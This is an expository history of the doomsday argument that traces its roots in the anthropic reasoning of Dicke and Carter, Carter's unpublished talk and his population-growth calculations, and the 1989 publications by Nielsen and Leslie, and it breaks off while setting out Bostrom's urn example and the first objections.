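# The origins of the doomsday argument: Brandon Carter, John Leslie and Holger Bech Nielsen

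## The anthropic principle before the doomsday argument, 1973 to 1983

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. It concerns the position of people alive today in a list of every human who will ever live, in order of birth. They are very near the top if humanity continues in large numbers for millions of years, but somewhere in the middle or towards the end if it dies out or dwindles within a few centuries. According to the argument, people should think it unlikely that they were born so unusually early, and should therefore give more probability to the shorter list.

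The physicist Brandon Carter presented the doomsday argument to an audience in the early 1980s. The physicist Holger Bech Nielsen published a version in 1989, and starting that same year the philosopher John Leslie explained it to general readers and other philosophers. By then Carter had already worked out most of the ideas behind the argument for a different purpose, which was to stop cosmologists from drawing bad inferences.

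### Bayes' rule

The reasoning runs on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Its handiest form uses odds. Take two rival hypotheses, A and B, and a piece of evidence E. The prior odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B before anyone takes E into account, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. Then

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

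where $P(E\mid A)$, the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if A is true.

Suppose a car will not start, and the owner is sure that the cause is either a flat battery or a broken starter motor. Batteries fail more often, so the owner gives the battery odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Then the owner tries the headlights, and they shine at full strength. That would happen perhaps one time in ten with a flat battery and nine times in ten with a broken starter. The ratio of likelihoods is 1/9, so the posterior odds are 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, and the probability of a flat battery falls from 75% to 25%. The car's failure to start does not help to separate the two faults, because either would cause it. Its likelihood ratio is 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Carter's examples of 1983 all concern evidence that seems to favour one hypothesis over another, as the headlights do, but in fact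 leaves the odds unchanged, as the failure to start does.

### Dirac's coincidence and Dicke's reply

Carter came to the subject through a puzzle about very large numbers. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, observed in *The Cosmological Constants* (1937), a letter to *Nature*, that the electric force between an electron and a proton is about $10^{39}$ times as strong as the gravitational force between them. He then expressed the age of the universe, which cosmologists at the time put at two billion years, in a tiny unit of time built from atomic constants, and again got about $10^{39}$.

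There is no obvious reason why two numbers that large, from unrelated parts of physics, should agree. Dirac proposed that all such numbers are simple functions of the age of the universe and grow with it. If so, gravity must weaken in inverse proportion to the age of the universe, and the number of protons and neutrons must increase as the square of the age. Dirac granted that there was no evidence of such an increase, but thought physics too imperfect to rule it out.

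The Princeton physicist Robert Dicke challenged Dirac's unstated assumption that we observe the universe at a random moment in its history. Bettini, in *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, a history of the subject, traces the objection to 1957 and finds its clearest version in a lecture of April 1958, where Dicke set two limits on what he called the epoch of man. Planets like ours need elements heavier than hydrogen, which stars must first make and scatter, and Dicke allowed at least a billion years for that. Life also needs a hot star nearby, and the longest-lived stars burn out after very roughly $10^{14}$ years. The version usually cited is a 1961 letter to *Nature*, in which Dicke wrote that the age of the universe is "limited by the criteria for the existence of physicists".

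Deriving the number $10^{39}$ from the limits also requires knowing what sets the lifetime of a star. This is largely the strength of gravity, the same quantity that appears in Dirac's coincidence. Lewis and Barnes (2021) explain in *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"* that writing Dicke's condition in terms of the fundamental constants, using a simple model of a star, reproduces the coincidence.

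Carter (2007), in *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning*, gives the calculation in Planck units, which set the speed of light, Newton's gravitational constant and the quantum constant $\hbar$ all equal to 1. Write $m_p$ for the mass of the proton in these units, roughly $10^{-19}$. The strength of gravity between two protons is then about $m_p^2$, and Dirac's coincidence amounts to the statement that the present age of the universe is about $1/m_p^3$. A star's lifetime is its store of nuclear energy divided by the rate at which it radiates. For a typical bright star this comes to

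$$\tau \approx \left(\frac{2e^2 m_\pi}{m_e}\right)^2 \frac{1}{m_p^3}$$

where $e$ and $m_e$ are the charge and mass of the electron and $m_\pi$ is the mass of the pion, a particle involved in the force that holds nuclei together. The squared factor works out at about 15, which counts as 1 in a calculation this crude. So the lifetime of a star is also about $1/m_p^3$, and physicists who live while ordinary stars are shining will find Dirac's coincidence even if gravity never changes. The agreement is good only to within a few powers of ten, but then so was the coincidence.

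Dirac replied in the same issue of *Nature*. According to Bettini, he admitted that he had no "decisive argument" against Dicke, but preferred his own hypothesis because it allowed habitable planets to exist indefinitely, so that life need never end. As Carter notes, observations have since shown that gravity does not weaken at anything like the rate Dirac predicted.

### The Cracow talk

Carter met the puzzle in Hermann Bondi's textbook *Cosmology* as a research student at Cambridge. In *The Significance of Numerical Coincidences in Nature*, a preprint that circulated in stencilled copies, Carter (1967) announced a plan to explain the coincidence by conventional physics, without a changing gravitational constant. Only Part I exists, and it deals with stars, planets and nuclei. Ellis (2011) points out in *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*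 that it contains no explicit anthropic argument. It also doesn't mention Dicke, an omission Carter regrets in a 2007 postscript, where he explains that the two had not yet met. Carter used the material for Part II in a talk at Princeton in February 1970, which also stayed unpublished. By then he was thanking Dicke for discussions and, as Bettini reports, placing Dirac's coincidence among those that one can explain only by considering "our own position as observers in the universe". The explanation of the coincidence is therefore Dicke's, as Carter acknowledges in print, and Carter added a general rule and a name.

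The name "anthropic principle" dates from September 1973, when the physicist John Wheeler asked Carter to put his ideas on record at a symposium in Cracow marking 500 years since the birth of Copernicus. In *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, published in the proceedings in 1974, Carter describes these ideas as a reaction against "exaggerated subservience to the 'Copernican principle'". Copernicus was right that we should not assume we are at the centre of the universe, but Carter objected that people had stretched this into a dogma that our situation cannot be special in any respect. That dogma is plainly false if life needs particular conditions that do not exist everywhere and at all times.

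Carter stated the principle in two forms. The weak anthropic principle is that the place, and above all the time, from which we observe the universe must be one in which observers can exist. The strong anthropic principle is that the universe's fundamental constants must allow observers to arise in it at some stage.

Dicke's explanation and the doomsday argument both use only the weak form. Ten years later, Carter said that he would not defend the strong form with the same conviction as the weak. By then he also regretted the word "anthropic", since the principle would apply just as well to an extraterrestrial civilisation, and thought "self-selection principle" might have been a better name.

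### Original and selected probabilities

In Cracow, Carter stated the principle only in words, as a warning. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) restated it as an instruction for using Bayes' rule. Most of that paper is a calculation about evolution, and it doesn't include his remarks on the human future, but its opening section contains the method on which the doomsday argument builds.

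Carter distinguishes two kinds of probability. The "original" probability $p_O(X)$ is what a theorist would read straight off a theory, with no thought for how anyone comes to observe X. The "selected" probability $p_S(X)$ takes account of that:

$$p_S(X) = p_O(X \mid S)$$

Here S stands for every condition that must hold for us to make the observation. Bayes' rule gives correct answers only when it uses selected likelihoods. Carter says that working scientists know this well when it comes to their instruments. He adds that S must also include "allowance for our own limitations as living organisms".

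He begins with a case that has nothing to do with observers. Wheat is disappearing from a barn, and two theories seem equally plausible beforehand, one blaming mainly mice and the other almost exclusively rats. Somebody sets a trap, and the first animal it catches is a mouse. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten of the animals in the barn are mice if the mouse theory is true, and one in ten if the rat theory is true. A theorist who put these original likelihoods, 0.9 and 0.1, into Bayes' rule would move from even odds to 9 to 1 in favour of mice.

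But the trap is an ordinary mousetrap, and a rat will not fit in it. The condition S is that the animal was one this trap could catch. Given S, the first catch is almost certain to be a mouse on the mouse theory, and almost certain to be a mouse on the rat theory as well, provided the barn has at least some mice in it. The ratio of selected likelihoods is about 1, the odds stay even, and the experiment has failed to discriminate. (How long the trap stood empty might well be informative, but that is a different piece of evidence from the species of the first catch.)

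In the second example, the observer takes the place of the trap. The two hypotheses are that life commonly develops on habitable planets and that it very rarely does. The evidence is that the only obviously habitable planet we have been able to examine, our own, has life on it. If life arises on half of all habitable planets under the first hypothesis and on one in a million under the second, the original likelihoods differ by a factor of 500,000, which looks like overwhelming support for the first.

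The selected likelihoods are equal. Whoever examines a planet for the first time is living on it, so the first planet available for inspection was bound to have life, however few such planets there are. The probability of the evidence is therefore 1 on either hypothesis, and the odds do not change. This removes a bad argument that life is common, one that Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had independently called "the statistical fallacy" in 1981. It does not show that life is rare, though Carter goes on to argue for that from the time evolution took on Earth. If astronomers instead picked a habitable planet at random around some nearby star and found life there, S would not have guaranteed the result. The original likelihoods would apply, and that single find would be strong evidence that life is common.

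Carter then applies the same procedure to Dirac's coincidence. If gravity weakens as Dirac supposed, the coincidence holds at all times and its original likelihood is about 1. If gravity is constant, the coincidence holds only during one period of cosmic history, and its original likelihood is low. Dicke's condition is that some stars must have burned out already while others are still burning. Adding this condition to S raises the selected likelihood under constant gravity to about 1, so Dirac's hypothesis loses its advantage.

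People often objected that some forms of life might not need stars and planets and could flourish at other times. Carter answers that we are not among them, and that this known fact about ourselves belongs in S. He also tries treating it as evidence instead, supposing that most observers in the universe are of the exotic kind. Our situation is then improbable if gravity is constant, but just as improbable if gravity weakens, unless someone can give a reason why weakening gravity should favour life around stars. The ratio is still about 1. One can therefore put a fact in either S or E, as long as one takes it into account.

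### The step still missing

In the examples of the mouse and the habitable planet, S acts as a filter. It rules out certain results, and those that remain have the same probability on both hypotheses. Such a filter removes nobody from human history, because every human who ever lives meets the conditions for being a human observer. Knowing that they meet these conditions therefore gives a person no reason to expect an early or a late place in the order of births. Assigning a probability to a particular place requires a further rule, that the person had an equal chance of being any of the people in question.

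Dicke's argument already relied on something like this. His lower limit is strict, since no observers could exist before stars had made the heavy elements. His upper limit is less strict, because on his own figures a few stars go on burning until the universe is thousands of times older than it is now, and some observers might live by their light. The conclusion that we should not expect to be among them requires weighting each period by the number of observers it contains. Carter did this in passing in the Cracow paper, where he wrote that the present age is "most likely" to be close to a typical stellar lifetime because energy-producing stars later become scarce. He made the rule explicit only later. In his 2004 talk *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, he prescribes that the prior probability for our own situation be uniform over "all observers sufficiently comparable with ourselves".

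That assumes more than the story of the barn does, and a person can accept the reasoning about mousetraps and still reject it. One could instead assign all the prior probability to the position one actually occupies, which Carter calls the autocentric principle. He allows that this is logically admissible, though useless for prediction. Anyone who adopts it can infer nothing from their own place in a sequence, because that place was certain from the start. The doomsday argument depends on the assumption of equal chances, extended to people who do not exist yet.

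## Carter's lecture and what he left out of print

In a talk he never published, Carter extended the assumption of equal chances to people not yet born. The 1983 paper with the mousetrap does not state the doomsday argument, although writers usually cite it as the source. Its calculation about evolution stops at the present day.

### The paper of 1983

Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and the Sun burns steadily for about 10 billion years. Carter found it strange that the two figures are so close, since nothing connects the complexity of living things with the physics that sets the life of a star. Let T be the time evolution would typically need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like ours if nothing interrupted it. If T were far shorter than 10 billion years, observers should have appeared here long ago. If T were about 10 billion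 years, the match would be a coincidence. Carter concluded that T is probably much longer than the life of a star, so that most habitable planets never produce observers before their star fails. On the few that do, observers are unlikely to appear very early, so their evolution takes a fair part of the star's life, as it did here.

He then used the time remaining to estimate how many highly improbable steps evolution had to get through. If there are n such steps, the probability of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to $t^n$. The larger n is, the closer the successes fall to the deadline, and the time left over comes to about 1/n of the star's life. The Sun is roughly halfway through, which suits one or two steps and makes three or more increasingly hard to accept. (If the Earth is due to become uninhabitable well before the Sun burns out, as Carter allowed, the number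 could be larger.)

None of this bears on how many humans will come after us. McCutcheon (2018) notes in *What, Precisely, is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* that Carter "didn't publish on Doomsday per se", and has to reconstruct the argument by analogy with the 1983 examples.

Carter came closest to the doomsday argument in print in a remark on the paper's last page. In the discussion after the lecture, the astronomer William McCrea said that some catastrophe seemed essential to Carter's scheme, and asked what would happen if it never came. Carter replied that he preferred to call the natural limits he had in mind "cut-offs", since some approach so slowly that a civilisation would have time to prepare. "Catastrophe" would better suit something like a man-made ecological disaster, which he said "might well be discussed with reference to the anthropic principle" but had nothing directly to do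 with what he had just presented. Only a reader who already knew the doomsday argument could recognise it in that remark.

### Cambridge or London

Carter gave his own account of the talk in July 2022, at a conference for his 80th birthday. In *Doomsday revisited*, Carter (2022) writes that the occasion reminded him of a meeting that his former classmate Martin Rees had organised at Cambridge when Carter was half that age. He says he first put the argument forward there but did not publish it.

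Rees, an astrophysicist, was also involved in the Royal Society meeting that produced the 1983 paper. Martins (2002) credits its proceedings to McCrea and Rees. Carter's recollection nearly fits that meeting in date but not in place, because the Royal Society is based in London. Forty years before the birthday conference is 1982, and the Royal Society volume, which also contains Rees and McCrea's *Large Numbers and Ratios in Astrophysics and Cosmology* (1983), came out in December 1983.

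Either Carter misremembered the city or he spoke at a separate gathering in Cambridge. His answer to McCrea is some evidence that the doomsday argument was not part of his Royal Society paper as delivered, since he is unlikely to have called man-made disaster a separate matter straight after presenting the argument. He could still have raised it there in conversation. In an April 2011 draft of *Anthropic measure of hominid (and other) terrestrials*, Carter (2011) wrote that he had made the point "informally about thirty years ago", but he cited the 1983 paper, which makes the occasion less clear. Kopf, Krtous and Page (1994) refer to "largely unpublished lectures" in the plural, so there may have been more than one occasion. The evidence supports a date of 1982 or 1983, but not much more precision.

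### The first calculation

As Carter put it in 2022, the assumption of equal chances favours futures in which about as many people are still to be born as have already lived, and makes futures with many more still to be born proportionately less likely. To make a forecast, he needed to know how many people had already lived.

At the meeting he assumed exponential growth of the kind Thomas Malthus had described, with a constant doubling time of about 35 years, roughly a human generation. Let N be the number of people in the present generation. The generation before it had N/2 members, the one before that N/4, and so on, so that all past generations together come to

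$$\frac{N}{2}+\frac{N}{4}+\frac{N}{8}+\dots = N$$

In this model, the dead do not outnumber the living. If the future holds about as many people as the past, only N more people can be born, but the next generation alone would have 2N if the doubling continued. Even if the future could hold ten times as many people as the past, the next three generations would exceed that limit, with 2N + 4N + 8N = 14N people. Growth would therefore have to stop drastically within a few generations, and Carter grants that one might fairly call this "doomsday".

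Carter also says he found the conclusion invalid before he could publish it. The population cannot have been doubling every 35 years for long, because at that rate the roughly 4.6 billion people alive in 1982 would trace back to a single couple in about the year 900. This left the assumption of equal chances intact but meant that the estimate of past lives was far too low. Carter does not explain why he also held back a corrected version. By his account, the uncorrected one circulated widely without his involvement.

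### Hyperbolic growth

When Carter looked at the United Nations' population estimates, he saw that the doubling time had itself been shrinking, by about half with each doubling. Exponential growth is proportional to the population. Here it was proportional to the square of the population:

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=\frac{N^2}{K}$$

where N is now the number of people alive at time t and K is a constant. The solution is a hyperbola,

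$$N=\frac{K}{t_d-t}$$

which becomes infinite at a date $t_d$. When N people are alive, the time left before that date is K/N, and once there are 2N people it is K/2N. The doubling has therefore taken K/2N years, and the next will take half as long.

In *Hominid evolution*, Carter (2010) says he noticed this pattern independently and learned only later that the physicist Heinz von Foerster had pointed it out in 1960 and Sebastian von Hoerner in 1975. He puts K at about 240 billion person-years, where a person-year is one year lived by one person. With that value, a population of one million takes 120,000 years to double, and a population of 3 billion takes 40 years. The world's population did grow from about 3 billion in 1960 to about 6 billion in 2000. The usual explanation for the square, which Carter adopts, is that more people make more inventions, and inventions such as clothing and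 the plough let the planet support more people.

In their own paper, von Foerster and two colleagues gave $t_d$ as Friday, 13 November 2026, and called it doomsday. They were warning about what would happen if population growth continued on its existing course, and their reasoning did not involve birth rank. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, an article for the day itself, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that the exact day was a joke, von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. The formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, then failed because people chose to have fewer children.

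Carter's later fit, which puts $t_d$ at about 2040, has also failed. It gives a population of 17 billion for 2026, about twice the true figure. He had expected the law to break down, since a population cannot keep doubling in less time than it takes to raise a generation. For the doomsday argument he needs the law only to count the people who have already lived.

The count is easiest in person-years. In a short time dt, a population of N lives through N dt person-years, and rearranging the growth law gives

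$$N\,dt = K\,\frac{dN}{N}$$

Adding this up while the population grows from $N_1$ to $N_2$ gives a total of

$$K \ln\frac{N_2}{N_1}$$

Because the ratio for a doubling is always 2, every doubling contains the same amount of human life, K ln 2, or about 166 billion person-years. The doubling from one million to two million people, which took more than 100,000 years, contained as much human life as the doubling from 3 billion to 6 billion.

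Dividing person-years by the average length of a life gives the number of people. For most of prehistory that average was only about 20 years, because so many children died, so there were about 8 billion people per doubling. Carter rounds this to 10 billion and counts about ten doublings since *Homo sapiens* emerged, which makes 100 billion past lives. Ten is slightly low, since his own estimates of one million people at the start and 6 billion in 2000 require between twelve and thirteen doublings, but twelve and a half doublings of 8 billion also come to 100 billion. These figures are good only to an order of magnitude, but they put the number of past lives at more than ten times the number of people now living, whereas the exponential model had made the two equal. The number of future people the argument allows grows by the same factor.

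### The finitude argument

By 2011 Carter thought the name "doomsday argument" drew too much attention to a sudden end. In the draft of that year he called it the finitude argument, because a long decline in population would fulfil the prediction just as well as a nuclear war.

Carter also replaced birth rank, which counts a baby who died after a week the same as someone who lived to eighty. He instead gives each period a probability proportional to the person-years lived in it. Person-years are also more practical, because nobody knows how many infants were born and died in prehistory, but the number of adults and older children alive at a given time is easier to estimate. He gets about 2.4 trillion person-years from the emergence of our species to the year 2000, which agrees with the older estimate of 100 billion births at an average of 25 years each.

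The finitude condition is then that the person-years still to come should not greatly exceed 2.4 trillion, unless we happen to live exceptionally early. Futures beyond this limit are possible, but they become less likely the further they exceed it. If the future contained ten times as much human life as the past, only one person-year in eleven would fall as early as ours or earlier.

Carter anticipates the objection that people alive today can't be treated as typical, since they live at a time when technology transforms the world within a single lifetime. He replies that the 6 billion people alive in 2000 will together live about half a trillion person-years, a fifth of the total for all human history before them. He considers that share too large for them to be exceptional compared with the past, but admits it is an untested supposition that they are equally unexceptional compared with the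 future.

The condition counts most obviously against what Carter calls the "economist's dream" of perpetual growth, and against the physicist Freeman Dyson's vision of descendants multiplying across the galaxy. It also counts against the "ecologist's dream", in which the population settles at a level the planet can sustain for good. The condition depends on the area under the population curve, and a constant population adds the same number of person-years every century, so the total grows without limit unless something ends it.

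If the population did hold steady until a sudden end, Carter estimates that the end would probably come "within a century or so", but his own figures imply a longer time. A population of 6 billion would take 400 years to live 2.4 trillion person-years. Counting births gives an even longer time, since another 100 billion births would take more than 700 years at about 130 million a year. Carter's estimate of a century is right only to within a factor of ten, which is the accuracy he generally works to.

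A declining population can last far longer, because each century uses up less of the allowance. If the population fell along the mirror image of the hyperbola by which it rose, every halving would use up 166 billion person-years, as every doubling did, and would take twice as long as the one before. The population would take more than 200,000 years to return to one million, and would use up only about as much human life as the past contained.

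Carter's preferred version rounds off the peak between the rise and the fall:

$$N=\frac{K}{\sqrt{(t_c-t)^2+\tau^2}}$$

Here $t_c$ is the date of the peak and τ is about 30 years, one generation. Far from the peak, the curve is almost identical to the hyperbola, and at the peak it equals K/τ, or 8 billion people. Carter put the peak at about 2030. The world's population has passed 8 billion and is still growing, so the curve has not been a good forecast. But it shows that the finitude condition is compatible with a human future of a hundred thousand years or more.

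He did not claim that this gentle decline was the most likely outcome. In the same draft he included a curve in which the population overshoots and then collapses, as Ireland's did in the potato famine, and he mentioned possible annihilation by weapons. The finitude condition limits the total amount of future human life but leaves open how it is spread over time, which Carter later called a political question. He also accepted that the anthropic principle is one falsifiable hypothesis among others, but he complained that Dirac and Dyson rejected its consequences because they disliked them.

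In 2022 Carter even found the reasoning relatively encouraging. If about 100 billion people are still to come, the 10 billion or so who might be caught up in a world-ending war in our lifetimes are a small minority of them, which he takes as a sign that no such war is imminent. But this conclusion depends on an early end having a low enough prior probability, because the likelihoods favor an early end. If a person is equally likely to be any human, the probability of being the 100-billionth is one divided by the total number of humans, so it is highest if the total is barely above 100 billion and the end is very near.

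## Into print: Nielsen and Leslie, 1988 to 1990

Holger Bech Nielsen, a particle physicist at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, was the next person after Carter known to have presented the doomsday argument in public. He raised it in 1988 while lecturing on the strengths of the fundamental forces at a summer school in Poland, and a journal published the lectures in 1989. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Ontario, also published the argument that year, after hearing about Carter's version second-hand.

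### Random dynamics

Nielsen's long-running project, random dynamics, assumes that the fundamental laws of nature are very complicated, whereas physicists usually expect laws to get simpler at deeper levels. In *Random Dynamics, Three Generations, and Skewness*, Nielsen says the aim is to derive the known laws from almost any very complicated fundamental model. If the fundamental laws are complicated enough, physicists may as well treat them as random, and it should make no practical difference which particular laws hold.

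*Randomness in Random Dynamics* places the complexity at around the Planck scale, far beyond the energies any experiment can reach. Most of it drops out at the lower energies we can study, leaving only the features that the candidate models share. Nielsen and Kleppe (2013), in *Towards a Derivation of Space*, compare this to a Taylor series, which writes a smooth function as a constant plus a term in x, a term in x² and so on. When x is small, the first few terms closely approximate the function, so a short stretch of even a very complicated curve looks like a straight line.

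### The lectures at Zakopane

Nielsen's paper, whose title begins *Random Dynamics and Relations Between the Number of Fermion Generations*, takes up 42 pages of the 1989 volume of *Acta Physica Polonica*. The Cracow School of Theoretical Physics' *Incomplete history of earlier Schools* lists it under the course held at Zakopane from 31 May to 10 June 1988. In the abstract, Nielsen refers to "my talks" and says he will "also talk about" the prediction about humanity, so he probably presented it at Zakopane rather than adding it only for the journal.

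Most of the paper is about physics. Nielsen and two colleagues had found relations between the fine structure constants, which measure the strengths of the forces in the standard model of particle physics, and the number of generations, the families into which quarks and leptons fall. These relations fitted the measured values surprisingly well. Nielsen and his colleagues predicted that there are only three generations, and he later stressed that they had made this prediction before experiments at LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, confirmed it.

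Nielsen's prediction about humanity is the last sentence of the abstract. He calls the subject "in a sense not even physics", though inspired by random dynamics, and predicts that within a few hundred years humanity "should be extinct or decrease appreciably in population". He allowed for a decline as well as a sudden end, as Carter later did by preferring the name "finitude argument". The success with the three generations does not support the forecast, because the number of quark families has no bearing on how long humanity will last.

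Nielsen doesn't explain in the paper's abstract how random dynamics led him to the idea. The most likely connection is that both ideas rely on typicality. Random dynamics assumes that our laws are typical of a huge range of possible laws, and the doomsday argument assumes that a person's birth rank is typical of all the ranks there will ever be.

### Where "a few hundred years" could come from

The abstract also contains no arithmetic, but at least two calculations based on the assumption of equal chances give a few hundred years. Both are reconstructions, and Nielsen may have used neither.

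Each needs the number of people born so far and the number born each year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the first at about 60 billion (Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*). In 1988 the world had about 5.1 billion people and roughly 27 births a year per thousand people, or about 140 million births a year.

The simpler way is to ask when future births will equal past births, since a random person has an even chance of being in the second half of the list. At a constant birth rate, the future would match the past after

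$$\frac{60\ \text{billion}}{140\ \text{million per year}} \approx 430\ \text{years}$$

Kopf and colleagues seem to have had a similar calculation in mind. They write that if humanity continued at present or growing numbers for more than "a few hundred additional years", we would be unlikely to find ourselves among the small fraction of people who have lived by now.

But a 50% chance is a weak basis for saying that humanity "should" be extinct. Someone who wanted 90% confidence would assume only that we are not in the first tenth of the list. Future births could then be up to nine times past births, or 540 billion, which would take about 3,900 years at 140 million a year.

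The second way gets the higher confidence and the shorter time together by assuming growth. In 1988 the world's population was growing by about 1.8% a year. If births grow at a rate r from a starting level of B a year, the number born in the next t years is

$$\frac{B\,(e^{rt}-1)}{r}$$

With B at 140 million and r at 0.018, this reaches 540 billion after only about 240 years. But by then about 360 billion people would be alive, and if the population levelled off long before that, the deadline would be much later. The first reconstruction is therefore more natural, although it supports a forecast only at even odds.

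The answer also depends heavily on the number of past births, which was very uncertain. In a 1990 passage that Bostrom quotes, Leslie allowed that up to about 30% of all humans born so far might be alive then. That would mean about 18 billion past births, and future births would match that number in about 130 years. By his 1996 newspaper article *The end is nigh*, Leslie had lowered the share to roughly one in ten, which implies a total close to Bostrom's 60 billion. Carter's later estimate of 100 billion gives about 710 years. Apart from the result based on Leslie's 30% figure, all of these fit the rough description "a few hundred years", provided the birth rate stays about where it was.

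### Nielsen's independence

It is harder to establish whether Nielsen found the argument by himself. Kopf and colleagues state without qualification that he did. Bostrom is less certain and adds that Nielsen "might have been influenced by Tipler". The physicist Frank Tipler, who wrote *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) with John Barrow, knew of Carter's argument and told others about it, but Bostrom gives no evidence that he told Nielsen.

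Bostrom cites a 1981 work by Nielsen, which would predate Carter's talk if Carter gave it in 1982 or 1983. The *Anthropic Principle Bibliography*, on the same website as Bostrom's chapter, lists only one item by Nielsen from that year, *Did God have to fine tune the laws of nature to create light?*, in a volume on particle physics. Judging by its title, the paper is about whether light would exist even if nobody had adjusted the laws of nature to produce it, which sounds like random dynamics and has no obvious connection with human extinction. The bibliography also lists the 1989 paper, which is the one Leslie cites in his later work, so Bostrom may have attached the wrong reference.

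His date also fits badly with his suspicion. If Nielsen had the argument in print by 1981, he can hardly have learned it from Tipler, unless Carter was talking about it earlier than the best evidence suggests. If he first presented it in 1988, Tipler could have influenced him, but nobody has shown that he did. Nielsen names random dynamics as his inspiration, and the abstract doesn't mention Carter or the anthropic principle. He could still have heard a rumour and forgotten it, but independent discovery seems more likely.

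Independent discovery would not be unusual. Bostrom says the argument "has been independently discovered many times over", and his examples include the physicist Stephen Barr and the astrophysicist Richard Gott. Gott's version, published in *Nature* in 1993, starts from the idea that if we observe something at no special moment, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of that thing's total span. Its future is then between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For 60 billion past births, that means between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. Unlike Leslie, Gott did not require a prior probability based on what we know about the actual dangers, which Bostrom considers a crucial flaw. Kopf and colleagues report that Gott later explained he was assuming a particular vague prior, equivalent to making the probability of a total of N humans proportional to 1/N.

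### From Carter to Leslie

In 1996 Leslie credited the discovery to Carter, who, he said, had "kept fairly quiet" about it. According to Bostrom, Leslie had heard rumours of it from Tipler. In *The Odds on Doomsday*, a review of Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996), Lubbock also says that the idea reached Leslie through academic rumour, and adds that Leslie then reconstructed the reasoning and published it. If so, Leslie's early papers are poor evidence for the details of Carter's talk, because the examples and wording may be Leslie's own even though the central idea is Carter's.

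Lubbock dates Carter's idea to 1980 and connects it with the nuclear missiles of the time. Both details conflict with Carter's own account, in which the first calculation was about population growth and the meeting took place around 1982. In February 1996, Leslie dated the discovery to "a dozen years ago", or about 1984, slightly later than Carter's recollections suggest.

Once Leslie heard the rumour that Carter had applied the anthropic principle to the human future, he could work out much of the reasoning from material he already knew. He had been writing about the principle since 1982, and his anthology *Physical Cosmology and Philosophy* (1990) reprinted both Dicke's 1961 letter and Carter's Cracow paper.

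Some accounts also credit Tipler with the name "doomsday argument". He may well have coined it, since he was spreading the idea by word of mouth, but the evidence is thin. Bostrom says that Tipler passed on the idea but not where the name came from. Leslie refers only to "what has come to be known as" the doomsday argument, which is an odd phrase to use if he remembered who had named it.

### Leslie's first publications

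Leslie's earliest text on the subject appears to be *Risking the World's End*, a six-page article published in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society* in 1989. The society's members are mostly nuclear scientists and engineers, an unusual audience for a new philosophical argument. The education journal *Interchange* reprinted the article in 1990.

The title and the choice of journals suggest that Leslie had a practical purpose. This would fit his later writing, in which, as Bostrom explains, he hoped that people who came to think extinction more likely would do more to reduce the risk. Reducing the known dangers still helps, because the argument only raises whatever probability of an early end those dangers already justify. Readers in the nuclear field had some influence over at least one of those dangers.

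Leslie's book *Universes* also came out in 1989. Its main subject is why the constants of physics seem suited to life, and whether many universes or a divine cause would explain it. The doomsday argument comes up on page 214. Bostrom credits Leslie with the first clear statement of the argument in print and dates it to 1989. The *Anthropic Principle Bibliography* lists *Universes* under that year but includes *Risking the World's End* only as the 1990 reprint, so readers can easily miss that the article had already appeared in the nuclear society's bulletin.

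Nielsen had lectured on the argument the year before Leslie's first article appeared, but it is less clear whose text was published first. Both came out in 1989, Nielsen's in the fifth issue of one journal and Leslie's in the third issue of another, so the issue numbers don't show which was earlier. The two papers are unlikely to have had many readers in common. Nothing in Nielsen's title would lead anyone interested in human extinction to the paper, and the same issue contained lectures on dark matter and collisions between atomic nuclei.

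*Is the End of the World Nigh?*, which appeared in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 1990, presented the argument to professional philosophers. In eight pages, Leslie argued that people should prefer to think of their own position in human history as fairly typical, and defended the consequences. He published *Doomsday Revisited* in the same journal two years later.

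## The argument as first stated, and the first objections

In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom quotes a passage from Leslie's 1990 article in the *Philosophical Quarterly* as characteristic of Leslie's reasoning. Leslie starts from the expectation that humanity will last for millions or even billions of years and perhaps spread through the galaxy. If it does, he is a very unusual human, possibly among the first 0.00001% ever to live. He then supposes that humanity is about to die out. In that case his position is quite ordinary, because the population has grown so fast that a large share of all humans so far are alive at the same time as he is (up to about 30% by his 1990 estimate, and about 10% by his later one).

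Leslie says we should favour the view that makes our own position "fairly typical rather than highly untypical", unless the evidence points the other way. Applying this rule to the two futures, he assumes that the human race will rapidly die out.

Taken literally, that last step goes too far. We need Bayes' rule, not just a preference for being typical, to work out how much to believe in an early end and how much contrary evidence would outweigh that belief.

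### The formula and the urns

Suppose N humans ever live, and a person is equally likely to be any of them. The probability of having a particular birth rank r is then

$$P(r\mid N)=\frac{1}{N}\quad\text{if } N\ge r$$

and zero if N is smaller than r. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(N\mid r)\propto\frac{P(N)}{N}\quad\text{for } N\ge r$$

A birth rank rules out every total smaller than itself, which nobody disputes. The argument also divides the probability of each remaining total, N, by N, and this step is disputed.

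Writers usually explain the doomsday argument with urns. In Bostrom's version, one urn holds ten balls and another holds a million, each numbered from 1 upwards. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the odds are now 100,000 to 1 that the urn is the small one. In the doomsday argument, the balls represent all the humans who will ever live, and the number on the ball represents one's birth rank.

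Bostrom's worked example has only two hypotheses, a total of 200 billion humans and a total of 200 trillion. Before considering birth rank, suppose we give the smaller total a probability of 5% and the larger one 95%. Our rank is around 60 billion, which is possible on either hypothesis. The posterior odds for the smaller total are

$$\frac{5}{95}\times\frac{1/(200\ \text{billion})}{1/(200\ \text{trillion})}=\frac{5}{95}\times 1000\approx 53$$

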